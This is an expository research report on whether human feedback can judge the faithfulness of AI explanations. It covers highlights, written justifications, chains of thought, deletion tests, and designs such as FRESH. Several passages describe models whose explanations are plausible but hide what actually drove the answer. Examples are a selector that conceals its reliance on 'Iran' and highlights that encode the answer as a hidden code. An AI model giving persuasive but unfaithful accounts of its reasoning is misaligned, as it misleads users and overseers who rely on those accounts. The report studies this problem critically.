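# Human feedback on AI explanations, and whether the explanations are faithful

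## Kinds of explanation, kinds of feedback, and two standards

In research on language models, an explanation is anything a system gives as the grounds for its answer: marked words in the input, a short justification in prose, or the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. People give feedback by marking the words that should count toward the answer, or by rating, choosing between and correcting a system's explanations. Researchers collect this feedback to check explanations and to train models to give better ones.

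People want explanations because the models are opaque. A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) name healthcare, finance and law as fields where this opacity matters most, because errors there have serious consequences and somebody must account for them.

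People can judge well enough whether an explanation makes sense to them, but an explanation can make perfect sense without describing what produced the answer.

### Three forms of explanation

This section illustrates each form of explanation with a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. The classifier receives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and answers "positive". *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a paper on testing explanations, uses the same sentence as an illustration.

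A highlight is a set of words from the input that an explanation method, or the model itself, identifies as decisive. Here it might be "gorgeous" and "seductive". A highlight doesn't show how the words affect the answer. Many papers call it a "rationale", a term also used for written justifications. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets of human explanations, prefer "highlight" because "rationale" suggests human-like intent. When the input has two parts, a highlight may pair words from one part with words from the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), gives a fact-checking example that pairs "the most populous county in the USA" in one text with "Los Angeles County" in the other.

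A written explanation is a justification in free text, such as "The reviewer admires the film's looks and its wit, and finds it alluring." It can include knowledge that the input lacks. Wiegreffe and Marasović reproduce an example in which one sentence describes a dog running on a track, another describes the dog running around his yard, and the label is "contradiction". The written explanation is that people do not usually have a race track in their yard, a fact that no selection of words from the two sentences contains.

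A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. For the film, it could read: "'Gorgeous' praises the images and 'witty' praises the script. 'Seductive' might be a warning, but beside the other two it reads as praise. Nothing here is critical, so the review is positive." Sun notes that researchers introduced the technique mainly to get better answers on arithmetic and other multi-step problems. The steps look like an explanation because they are readable, but this is something of a by-product.

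Text of either kind can influence the model's answer only if the model writes the text first. The model then computes its answer from the input and the text together, though the text is not guaranteed to affect the answer. A justification written after the answer cannot have been used to reach it, but may still correctly describe how the model did so.

### Where a highlight comes from

Most highlights come from an attribution method, which scores each input token (a word or piece of a word) by its influence on the output. The several families of attribution methods measure different things.

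Attention methods use weights that the model already computes. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer assigns weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Attention methods treat a large weight as a sign of importance. Researchers dispute that inference, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes.

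Gradient methods measure how fast the output would change if the input changed very slightly. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how sensitive the "positive" score is to small changes in those numbers. Calculating it requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed commercial models do not usually provide.

Deletion, also known as occlusion, needs only the model's outputs. To score "gorgeous", it removes the word, runs the classifier on "a witty, seductive movie", and measures the change in the classifier's confidence. Its weakness is that words can substitute for one another. Removing any one of the three compliments may make little difference because the other two remain.

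LIME avoids this problem by deleting many different combinations of words. It records the classifier's output for each combination and fits a linear formula to the results. Each word's coefficient in the formula is its score. A related method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a word adds across all combinations of the other words. Five words allow 32 combinations, and each further word doubles the number, so SHAP has to estimate the average for a review of ordinary length.

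Researchers can also ask the model to explain itself. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) instructed ChatGPT to classify a film review and score the importance of every word and punctuation mark from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). For a review praising a "rare combination of entertainment and education", one sample response gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75, "rare" 0.5 and "of" zero. The model generated these scores as text, although they look like the output of an attribution method. Because people do not produce scores to three decimal places, Huang and colleagues also tried the more natural request of asking for only the most important words.

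Scores become a highlight once someone sets a cut-off. Basu and Chakraborty keep the top fifth of the tokens in their experiments and two words of five in their illustration. In that illustration, attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", while gradients pick out "a" and "movie" for the same sentence and the same answer.

### Feedback on words and on whole explanations

Token-level feedback consists of human marks on single words or tokens. An annotator who sees the film sentence with the label "positive" might mark "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" as the reasons for it, and those words form the human highlight. Annotators can also mark words that should not count, for example by striking out "movie" from a model's highlight. When several people mark the same text, their marks have to be merged. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*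 (2025) keeps a token if at least half of the annotators who marked that text chose it.

Which words annotators mark depends on their instructions. Wiegreffe and Marasović list instructions that ask for words "justifying", "supporting" or "determining" the label, and others that ask for words essential or merely useful to it. An annotator asked for only enough words to justify "positive" can stop at "gorgeous", while one asked for all the evidence should mark all three adjectives.

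Rationale-level feedback applies to a whole explanation or to one of its steps. A person might give the written explanation above four points out of five, or prefer it to one such as "The text is about a movie, and people tend to write about movies they like." She might also rewrite the clause about allure, or flag the step in the chain of thought where the model treats "seductive" as a possible warning. *R3* (2025) is a paper on reward models, which learn to score responses as people would so that developers can train other models with the scores. It includes a human check of whole reasoning traces for factual correctness and logical coherence.

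Marking words in a text identifies the evidence for a label, but not the reasoning that connects the evidence to the label. A rating covers that reasoning, but a low score doesn't show which step was responsible.

### Four uses of the feedback

Researchers can use a human explanation as a reference. They compare the words a person highlighted with the words the model highlighted and measure the overlap. The highlight "gorgeous, seductive" shares two words with the annotator's three, and "a, movie" shares none. A person's written justification can likewise serve as a reference for a model's written explanation.

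Ratings don't require a reference explanation. People score explanations on qualities such as clarity or how convincing they are, and those scores are the measurement. This suits written explanations, since two good justifications of the same answer may share very few words.

Feedback can also be a training signal, and Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish two aims for this use. The first is a better classifier. A model that learns which words people marked, as well as which label they gave, gets more information from each review. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, study a version in which training steers the model's attention towards the words people highlighted. The second aim is a model that explains its own predictions, which it learns to do by imitating human explanations. Ratings and choices can also be used in training, often through a reward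 model.

The last use is correcting a faulty model, which *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) treats as a field of its own. Someone sees "movie" highlighted, concludes that the classifier has learned a shortcut, and tells the system to ignore the word. The system then changes the model to match, and this may well involve further training. Correction differs from the other uses because the person is responding to a fault that the explanation seemed to reveal. If the explanation was wrong about the model, the person is correcting a fault that does not exist.

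### Plausibility and faithfulness

The two standards are usually called plausibility and faithfulness. These names go back to a handful of papers, of which later work mostly cites *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing and sensible people find an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Sun adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps a person do something, such as decide when to rely on the model.

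Plausibility depends on how an explanation seems to its audience, so researchers can measure it by asking them. Faithfulness depends on whether the explanation matches the model's computation. People don't see that computation, so their approval can't establish that an explanation is faithful. For example, a person might highlight the words that make "positive" the right label for a sentence, but the classifier may have relied on something else to produce that label.

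Both standards are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because every explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

"What produced the answer" is still a loose phrase. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most papers either leave it informal or substitute a particular test, and proposes a formal definition for attribution scores. The definition applies to a given model, a family of interventions on the input (such as masking words) and a tolerance. The scores are faithful if they predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. Suppose "gorgeous" has a high score and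 "a" has a score near zero. Masking "gorgeous" must then lower the model's confidence by about as much as its score implies, and masking "a" must barely change it. The definition includes the training condition because a model that has never seen text with gaps may react to the gap rather than the missing word. This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of a model's reasoning, and under it the same scores can be faithful for one family of interventions and unfaithful for another.

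Researchers who work on summarisation use "faithful" in a sense unrelated to the one in this report: they call a text faithful when its source supports it. *R3* uses the word this way when it reports a check on whether summaries of reasoning traces are faithful to the traces. An explanation can be faithful to its source without showing what the model relied on. For example, "The reviewer calls the film gorgeous and seductive" is true to the review whatever the classifier did with those adjectives. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) says that explanations made of verbatim quotations make a model's reasoning auditable. That claim calls for caution, because a reader can check that a quotation appears in the document but cannot tell from the quotation whether the model relied on it.

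### Four cases

Whether a highlight is faithful depends on the model behind it. For example, two classifiers might both label the film sentence positive. The sound classifier responds to the three adjectives. The shortcut classifier responds only to "movie", because it learned from reviews in which people who liked a film happened to write "movie" and people who disliked it wrote "film". Either classifier might come with a highlight of the adjectives or of "movie".

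| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Sound classifier, adjectives highlighted. The explanation makes sense and is correct. | Shortcut classifier, adjectives highlighted. The user sees good grounds, and the reliance on "movie" stays hidden. |
| **Implausible** | Shortcut classifier, "movie" highlighted. The explanation looks absurd and exposes a bad model. | Sound classifier, "movie" highlighted. The explanation looks absurd and casts suspicion on a good model. |

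Someone who sees only the highlight can tell whether it looks sensible (the row), but not whether it is faithful (the column). An absurd highlight may point to a fault in the model or in the explanation method, an ambiguity that Palikhe and colleagues also note. It still gives her a reason to investigate, for instance by removing "movie" and checking whether the model's confidence changes. Highlighted adjectives look sensible, so they give her no reason to check. A rater who scores explanations by how sensible they look will mark down the highlight that exposes the shortcut and reward the one that conceals it.

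Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she believes is the model's actual reasoning. Her decision has legal consequences, and the more plausible the explanation is, the less reason she has to doubt it.

Such explanations can arise without any intent to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component learns from human-written justifications and then writes one for each answer. The component learns what people say in support of a label, which may not match the model's reasons for choosing it. It could give the same sentence about looks and wit for both the sound classifier and the shortcut classifier.

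## What a human judge can and cannot tell from an explanation

When two different models produce the same explanation, a reader cannot tell from it which model made the decision. Suppose a bank tests two models for deciding loan applications. The debt model declines applicants whose debts exceed half their yearly income. The postcode model does not use debts and declines anyone from certain postcodes, because earlier borrowers there often defaulted. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £20,000 lives in one of those postcodes. Both models decline her application, and both output the explanation "The applicant's debts are too high for her income."

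### The same-score argument

A judge who rates this explanation sees the application, the answer and the explanation, which are identical for the two models. She therefore has no grounds for giving them different scores, even though the explanation is faithful to the debt model and unfaithful to the postcode model.

A human judge's score is a function S(x, y, e) of the input x, the answer y and the explanation e. Faithfulness is a function F(M, x, y, e), because it also depends on the model M. If two models give the same answer and explanation for the same input but differ in faithfulness, S gives both the same score, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Raters vary, but averaging over more of them only gives a steadier estimate of S. Using loan officers as judges, or a reward model that sees only text, would change S, but S still would not depend on M.

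A judge who sees only the application, the answer and the explanation can't tell whether the explanation is faithful, because models that match on all three can still reach the answer in different ways, and faithfulness depends on how the model reached it. Ratings could still correlate with faithfulness. If most models that cite debts do rely on them, highly rated explanations will mostly be faithful. But finding out whether those models rely on debts requires examining the models, not just the ratings.

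The simplest examination is to change the application and run both models again.

| Application | Debt model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| High debts, listed postcode | Declines | Declines |
| High debts, other postcode | Declines | Approves |
| Low debts, listed postcode | Approves | Declines |

The bank may have to invent the applications in the lower two rows. If the people in its files with high debts are exactly those who live in a listed postcode, the two models agree on every real case.

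An attribution method could also tell the two models apart, since the postcode should score high in the model that uses it and near zero in the other, but only if the method's scores are faithful. Researchers with access to the models' internals could find the values that encode the postcode, overwrite them and see whether the decision changes. They would need to overwrite the values because a model can encode a postcode without using it.

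### Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion. They argue that human ratings of quality should be kept out of faithfulness evaluation, because a person who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. For similar reasons, they say, nobody can supply correct explanations for a system to learn from. The first argument is a little hasty, since an auditor may know from tests that a model uses postcodes and still want an explanation of one particular refusal. But her knowledge would still come from the tests, not from reading the explanation.

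They also exclude gold labels, the answers that people have supplied as correct, because explanations have to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. If the postcode model rejects a reliable borrower, a faithful explanation gives the postcode as the reason, and a test built around the correct answer may penalise it for that.

They also don't accept better decisions by users as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users trust the predictions with nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what the model relied on.

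The remaining option is to test the model. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests, but don't endorse these assumptions.

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful. So is an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's own.
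- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical applications with the same outcome should then get nearly identical explanations.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. This is what justifies deleting the highlighted words and watching the answer.

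Exceptions to these assumptions are easy to find. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always produce the same result, contrary to the model assumption. The linearity assumption fails when parts of the input can substitute for one another, like the three compliments in the film sentence.

Counterexamples are easy to find, so researchers had fallen into a pattern of proving one method after another unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call this unproductive, which is another reason they think faithfulness is a matter of degree. They leave the question of how to measure that degree to later work. The same-score argument is also a counterexample, so it shows that ratings can miss an unfaithful explanation but not how often they do.

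### Plausibility as an incentive

Jacovi and Goldberg are more critical of plausibility in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where they describe it as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach, assign blame or persuade, among other purposes. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. A developer who trains a model to give plausible explanations is training it to persuade. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather show the user the steps and let her decide whether they are plausible.

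Their example is a system in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor gives an answer after seeing only those words. In an invented review, the writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. The system labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned from human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. So it classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" and sends the predictor "disappointed", which a person might well have marked. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer to positive.

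The highlight is accurate in a narrow sense, since the predictor saw only the highlighted text. In such systems, the pattern of highlights can even encode the answer, regardless of what the words mean. But a user will think the model gave too much weight to one gloomy word. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference to that between an innocent mistake and a lie.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that it must be plausible to be intelligible. Whether this conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg depends on whether "plausible" means that the explanation is a believable account of how the model works or that it gives a good reason for the decision. "We declined her because of her postcode" is intelligible and believable as an account of how a bank's model works, but it is a poor reason for refusing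 somebody a loan. Asking raters only how convincing an explanation is can mix up these two judgments.

### Do people report their own reasons?

Researchers often compare a model's explanation with a human one, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people's explanations are often unfaithful to their own thinking. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, described the 1977 paper as perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies, but knew of no research programme that was continuing its work.

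In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied its influence when the interviewers raised it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause. A stocking's knit or sheerness seems a better reason to prefer it than its place on the table.

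A study by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same article, tested this more closely. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated her and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from short descriptions of the details. For ratings of her intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore held that even an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

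They admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies didn't show that people could never report accurately. Smith and Miller went further in a 1978 reply in the same journal, calling the claim unfalsifiable and saying that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. They analyzed the Nisbett and Bellows data themselves and found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking case concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. On that view, a shopper could know how she compared the stockings without knowing why she chose the last pair.

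The most substantial evidence against Nisbett and Wilson comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw the same choices, and earned more for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices, so the reports pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson set. But the conditions made accurate reporting easier, because the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and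 about half of those choosing homes used only one attribute. Even so, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

People probably know more about their own reasons than the stocking experiment suggests, at least for deliberate choices between listed features. It isn't clear how far this applies to annotators, who usually mark the words that justify a label and may never ask themselves what led them to choose it. Even a perfect self-report would describe the person who gave it, not the model.

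### What human judgement can still contribute

People can detect some unfaithful explanations just by reading them. If an explanation includes the claim that the model read the applicant's age on the form, and the form has no field for age, the explanation is false whichever model gave it. The same is true if the postcode is called decisive in one sentence and irrelevant in the next. Two models that give the same answer and the same faulty explanation of this kind can't differ in faithfulness, because neither is faithful. But an explanation without such faults may still be unfaithful, and a factual error doesn't always make an explanation unfaithful. If the debts are given as £200,000 instead of £20,000, the model may really have misread the figure.

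People can also object to reasons that should not count. If an explanation cites the postcode, only a person can say that a bank shouldn't refuse a loan on that ground, because no measurement of the model can settle that. This reply is consistent with all three premises, but not with the further assumption that people rate explanations only to measure faithfulness. However, before the bank changes its model in response, it needs to know that the model does use the postcode.

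*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) found that people did little better than chance at identifying which steps mattered in a model's chain of thought for simple arithmetic problems. This casts doubt on another reply, that models with the same explanation rarely reach their answers differently, so an attentive reader can usually tell what mattered. The study tested something close to that claim. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. Eighty people with university degrees then picked, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

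In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the sentence that first repeats this distance did not affect the later sentence, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The model could still find the distance in the problem itself, and a deletion test does not count a sentence as influential if its content is available elsewhere. Participants may have had a broader idea of influence. Levy and colleagues also measured effects on a later sentence, not on the final answer. Still, their result gives little support to the idea that careful reading is enough.

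If a judge could see more than the explanation, such as the models' decisions on the altered applications in the table, the premise about what she sees would no longer hold. She could then easily tell the two loan models apart, but she would be relying mostly on the test results.

The remaining reply rejects the premise that faithfulness depends on how the model reached its answer. If a faithful explanation is instead one that helps an observer predict the model's answers on other inputs, a property called simulatability, then human judgement becomes part of the measurement. An observer who reads that the applicant's debts were too high will expect the model to approve her once she has paid them off. That prediction will be right for the debt model and wrong for the postcode model, so it distinguishes two models that the observer's ratings could not. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list a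 test of this type, called forward simulation, in which people guess the model's decision from the input and the explanation alone. Such experiments still need the model's real answers to check the guesses against, and their results depend on which inputs the experimenters choose. If the bank uses only applications from its own files, where high debts and listed postcodes always go together, observers will predict both models perfectly from the explanation about debts, and the test will not reveal that this explanation is wrong for the postcode model.

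## Testing highlighted words by changing the input

Changing the loan application distinguished the debt model from the postcode model, although their explanations were identical. Researchers can test a highlight in much the same way, by removing words from a text, running the model again, and checking whether its confidence changes as the highlight implies. Nobody has to judge whether the highlight makes sense, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers remove the words.

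### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them as follows. Here x is the full text, R is the highlight, and s is the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

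- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when the highlighted words are removed. If the test works, a large fall shows that the model depended on those words and couldn't make up for them from the rest of the text. Sufficiency is how much confidence falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so a lower value is better. A value near zero shows that those words are enough to support the answer.

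Both measures can detect the shortcut classifier, which responds only to "movie", when its highlight shows the adjectives. Deleting the adjectives leaves "movie" in the text, so the classifier's confidence barely changes and comprehensiveness is near zero. Keeping only the adjectives removes "movie", so confidence falls.

A highlight can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For the sound classifier, "gorgeous" alone may be sufficient, but removing it changes little because two compliments remain. Highlighting the entire text scores very well on both measures but explains nothing, so only highlights of similar length can be compared fairly. ERASER therefore averages the scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top half.

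The measures can even rank two highlights of equal length in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this using an invented model with four input features, which can stand for words. The model gives the full input a score of 1, and adding a word never lowers the score.

| Highlight | Score with only these words | Score without them | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
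|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Words 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Words 2 and 3 rank first on sufficiency, and words 3 and 4 rank first on comprehensiveness. Words 1 and 2 rank last on both, yet deleting either one alone lowers the score more than deleting any other word, so an attribution method based on single deletions would pick them. The proof doesn't show how often real models behave like this. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures check different claims about the model, and that anyone who picks one has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

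### Comparing a highlight with random words

A raw score is hard to interpret because removing any words from a short text often lowers confidence. Basu and Chakraborty deal with this in two steps, which they illustrate with the film sentence.

The classifier gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for the full sentence and 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive". Dividing one by the other would flatter the highlight, since the classifier gives "positive" 0.50 even when there is no text at all. By that reckoning an empty highlight would keep 64% of the confidence. Basu and Chakraborty therefore subtract the empty-input score first:

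signal retained = (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22 / 0.28 ≈ 79%

They then repeat the test, but replace the other words instead of deleting them. The replacements come from other texts in the dataset, after a filter removes words that would reveal a label. The score is now 0.61, and the retained signal is 0.11 / 0.28, or 39%.

In the second step, Basu and Chakraborty compare the highlight with 50 random word sets of the same size, treated the same way. The win rate is the share of random sets that retain less signal than the highlight does.

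| | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Signal retained | 79% | 39% |
| Win rate against random sets | 92% | 68% |

The result from one sentence is weak evidence either way. A win rate of 92% means four of the 50 random sets did at least as well as the highlight, which gives a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10, under the study's formula. A win rate of 68% gives 17/51, or 0.33. The main experiments use 500 texts per task.

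Those experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: judging short film reviews, judging long ones, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the inference task). Testing attention and gradient highlights for each model and task gives 56 settings under deletion. In 18 settings the win rate was below 50%, so the highlight did worse than random words. The study's tables show that 14 of the 18 were gradient highlights. Six of the 18 were within three percentage points of 50%, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but others were far lower. For the film sentence, gradients in Llama 3.1 picked out "a" and beat none of the random sets, whether the researchers deleted the other words or replaced them.

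The largest gap between deletion and replacement was for Llama 3.2's attention highlights on the inference task, which had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. Gradient highlights stayed at about 83% under both. Attention therefore looks slightly better than gradients if words are only deleted, but worse than chance if they are only replaced.

That gap is an extreme case. On short texts, the median gap for attention highlights was 1.7 points, and switching methods moved 5 of 28 attention settings across the 55% line, above which Basu and Chakraborty count a result as positive evidence. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement between them as real uncertainty about the highlight.

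These results come from one preprint, and its largest model is small by current standards. Some models were also poor at the tasks. In a side experiment, GPT-2 was right on about a third of inference examples, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. Rewording the prompt changed the win rate of its gradient highlights from 14.7% to 68.6%. The study is good evidence that the method of removal can change a verdict, but its percentages may not carry over to larger models.

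### Why shortened texts mislead

For a classifier trained on whole reviews, an input like "gorgeous seductive" is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's output may therefore change because the input is unusual rather than because of the missing words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this common way of describing the problem focuses on the wrong question. For a given trained model, removing the words is clearly what changed the prediction. They worry instead that the new prediction depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers the model started training with, because the model has learned nothing from data about inputs with words missing. People who read a highlight expect it to reflect what the model learned, not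 those accidents.

One example is a classifier that learns sentiment from single words in a dictionary. To test a highlight, a researcher replaces the word with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word. Every test then depends on the classifier's output for a mask by itself, an input that never appeared in training.

Some ways of removing words distort the input less than others. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that researchers often adapt into classifiers, and removed the same random words in five ways. They measured how far accuracy fell, treating a larger fall as a sign of a stranger input. Using the mask token or blocking the model's attention to the missing words worked best. Setting the words' internal values to zero was up to 10 points worse. Averaging over plausible substitutes from another language model was regularly that much worse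 too, even though the resulting texts should look the most natural. Perhaps the substitutes added new meanings.

The advice to use masks doesn't hold for every model. GPT-2's original training, unlike BERT's, did not include masked text. When Basu and Chakraborty masked words in GPT-2's input, attention highlights had a win rate of 13%, compared with about 60% when the words were deleted, and they stopped using masks for models of that type.

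A more thorough remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with half or more of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared.

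Highlights often scored worse on these retrained models. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, one search method's highlights fell from 56 points to 32 in comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues infer that good scores are easier to get on ordinary models, because strange fragments of text easily push their confidence towards 0 or 1.

The search method in that comparison was crude. It drew random highlights, scored each with the measure in question, and kept the best, within a limit of about 1,000 runs of the model. On sufficiency it still beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Hase and colleagues recommend using their own, better search algorithm on models that have learned to handle gaps. But when a search picks a highlight for its score, that score is no longer independent evidence that the highlight is faithful.

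Retraining also produces a different model, and an auditor wants to know about the one people use. Basu and Chakraborty object to F-Fidelity, a related method that adapts a model to altered texts before testing it, because it changes the model. The same objection applies to Hase and colleagues' remedy if the retrained model is only a copy made for the test, but not if the developer puts it into use. Basu and Chakraborty don't change the model. They rely on their random sets, which leave fragments about as odd as the highlight does. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the fragments more natural.

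### Models that see only the highlight

A developer can also build the system so that the unhighlighted words never reach the part that gives the answer. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, do this with a design called FRESH:

1. A support model learns the task from full texts, and an attribution method scores the words in each text.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a highlight, for example by keeping the top fifth of the words.
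3. A separate predictor learns the task from the highlights alone and gives the final answer.

For the film sentence, the predictor might receive only "gorgeous seductive", so it couldn't rely on "movie", however complicated its workings are. Jain and colleagues therefore call the highlight faithful by construction, and note that this holds even if the attribution scores were unfaithful to the support model. The design also avoids the problem of unnatural inputs, because the predictor has only received fragments.

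FRESH can be less accurate than a model given the full text, though the gap varies a lot. In figures that Jacovi and Goldberg compiled from studies with different architectures, FRESH's error rate was 90% higher on short film reviews but no higher on a reading-comprehension dataset.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main objection is that the guarantee covers the predictor but not the choice of words. The selector may determine the answer before the predictor receives any words, as in the review about Iran. In another of their examples, a long review of a book holder praises its strength but complains about the price and the clamps. If the highlight is only the word "nice", the selector has already determined the answer. A user who suspects that the price didn't affect the answer can't check this from the highlight.

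A selector can also encode the answer in the pattern of its highlights. For example, it might highlight the opening words of positive reviews and the closing words of negative ones, or include commas for one label and full stops for the other. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards correct answers regardless of how the selector passes them to the part of the system that predicts the label.

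Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlights contain such codes by training a classifier to predict a system's answers from only the positions of the highlighted words. The classifier predicted FRESH's answers correctly 35% of the time on news with four topics (chance is 25%) and 54% of the time on long film reviews (chance is 50%). It reached 69% on the same reviews for an older system by Lei and colleagues, which trains the selector and predictor together. In another experiment, they used only the highlight's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On a task with 20 topics, these predicted FRESH's answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the same counts from the full text.

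So the positions contain information about the answer, though not much in FRESH's case. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor uses that information. The pattern may also have a harmless explanation, such as informative words tending to come earlier in sports news than in business news. But the design doesn't prevent the predictor from using the highlighting as a code for the answer, so a user can't assume that it relied on the meaning of the highlighted words.

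Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first answers from the full text, a selector then picks some words, and a final check confirms that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the answer, because the model has already given it. To prepare the model for fragments, Jacovi and Goldberg also train it on randomly highlighted texts, much as Hase and colleagues do. But the guarantee is weaker than FRESH's, because the check shows only that the words are enough to produce the answer, not that the model relied on them when it had the whole text.

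### Tests with planted grounds

All these tests would be easier to judge if researchers knew which words the model used. They can know this if they plant a shortcut in the training data and confirm that the model has learned it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, points out that human highlights can't fill the same role.

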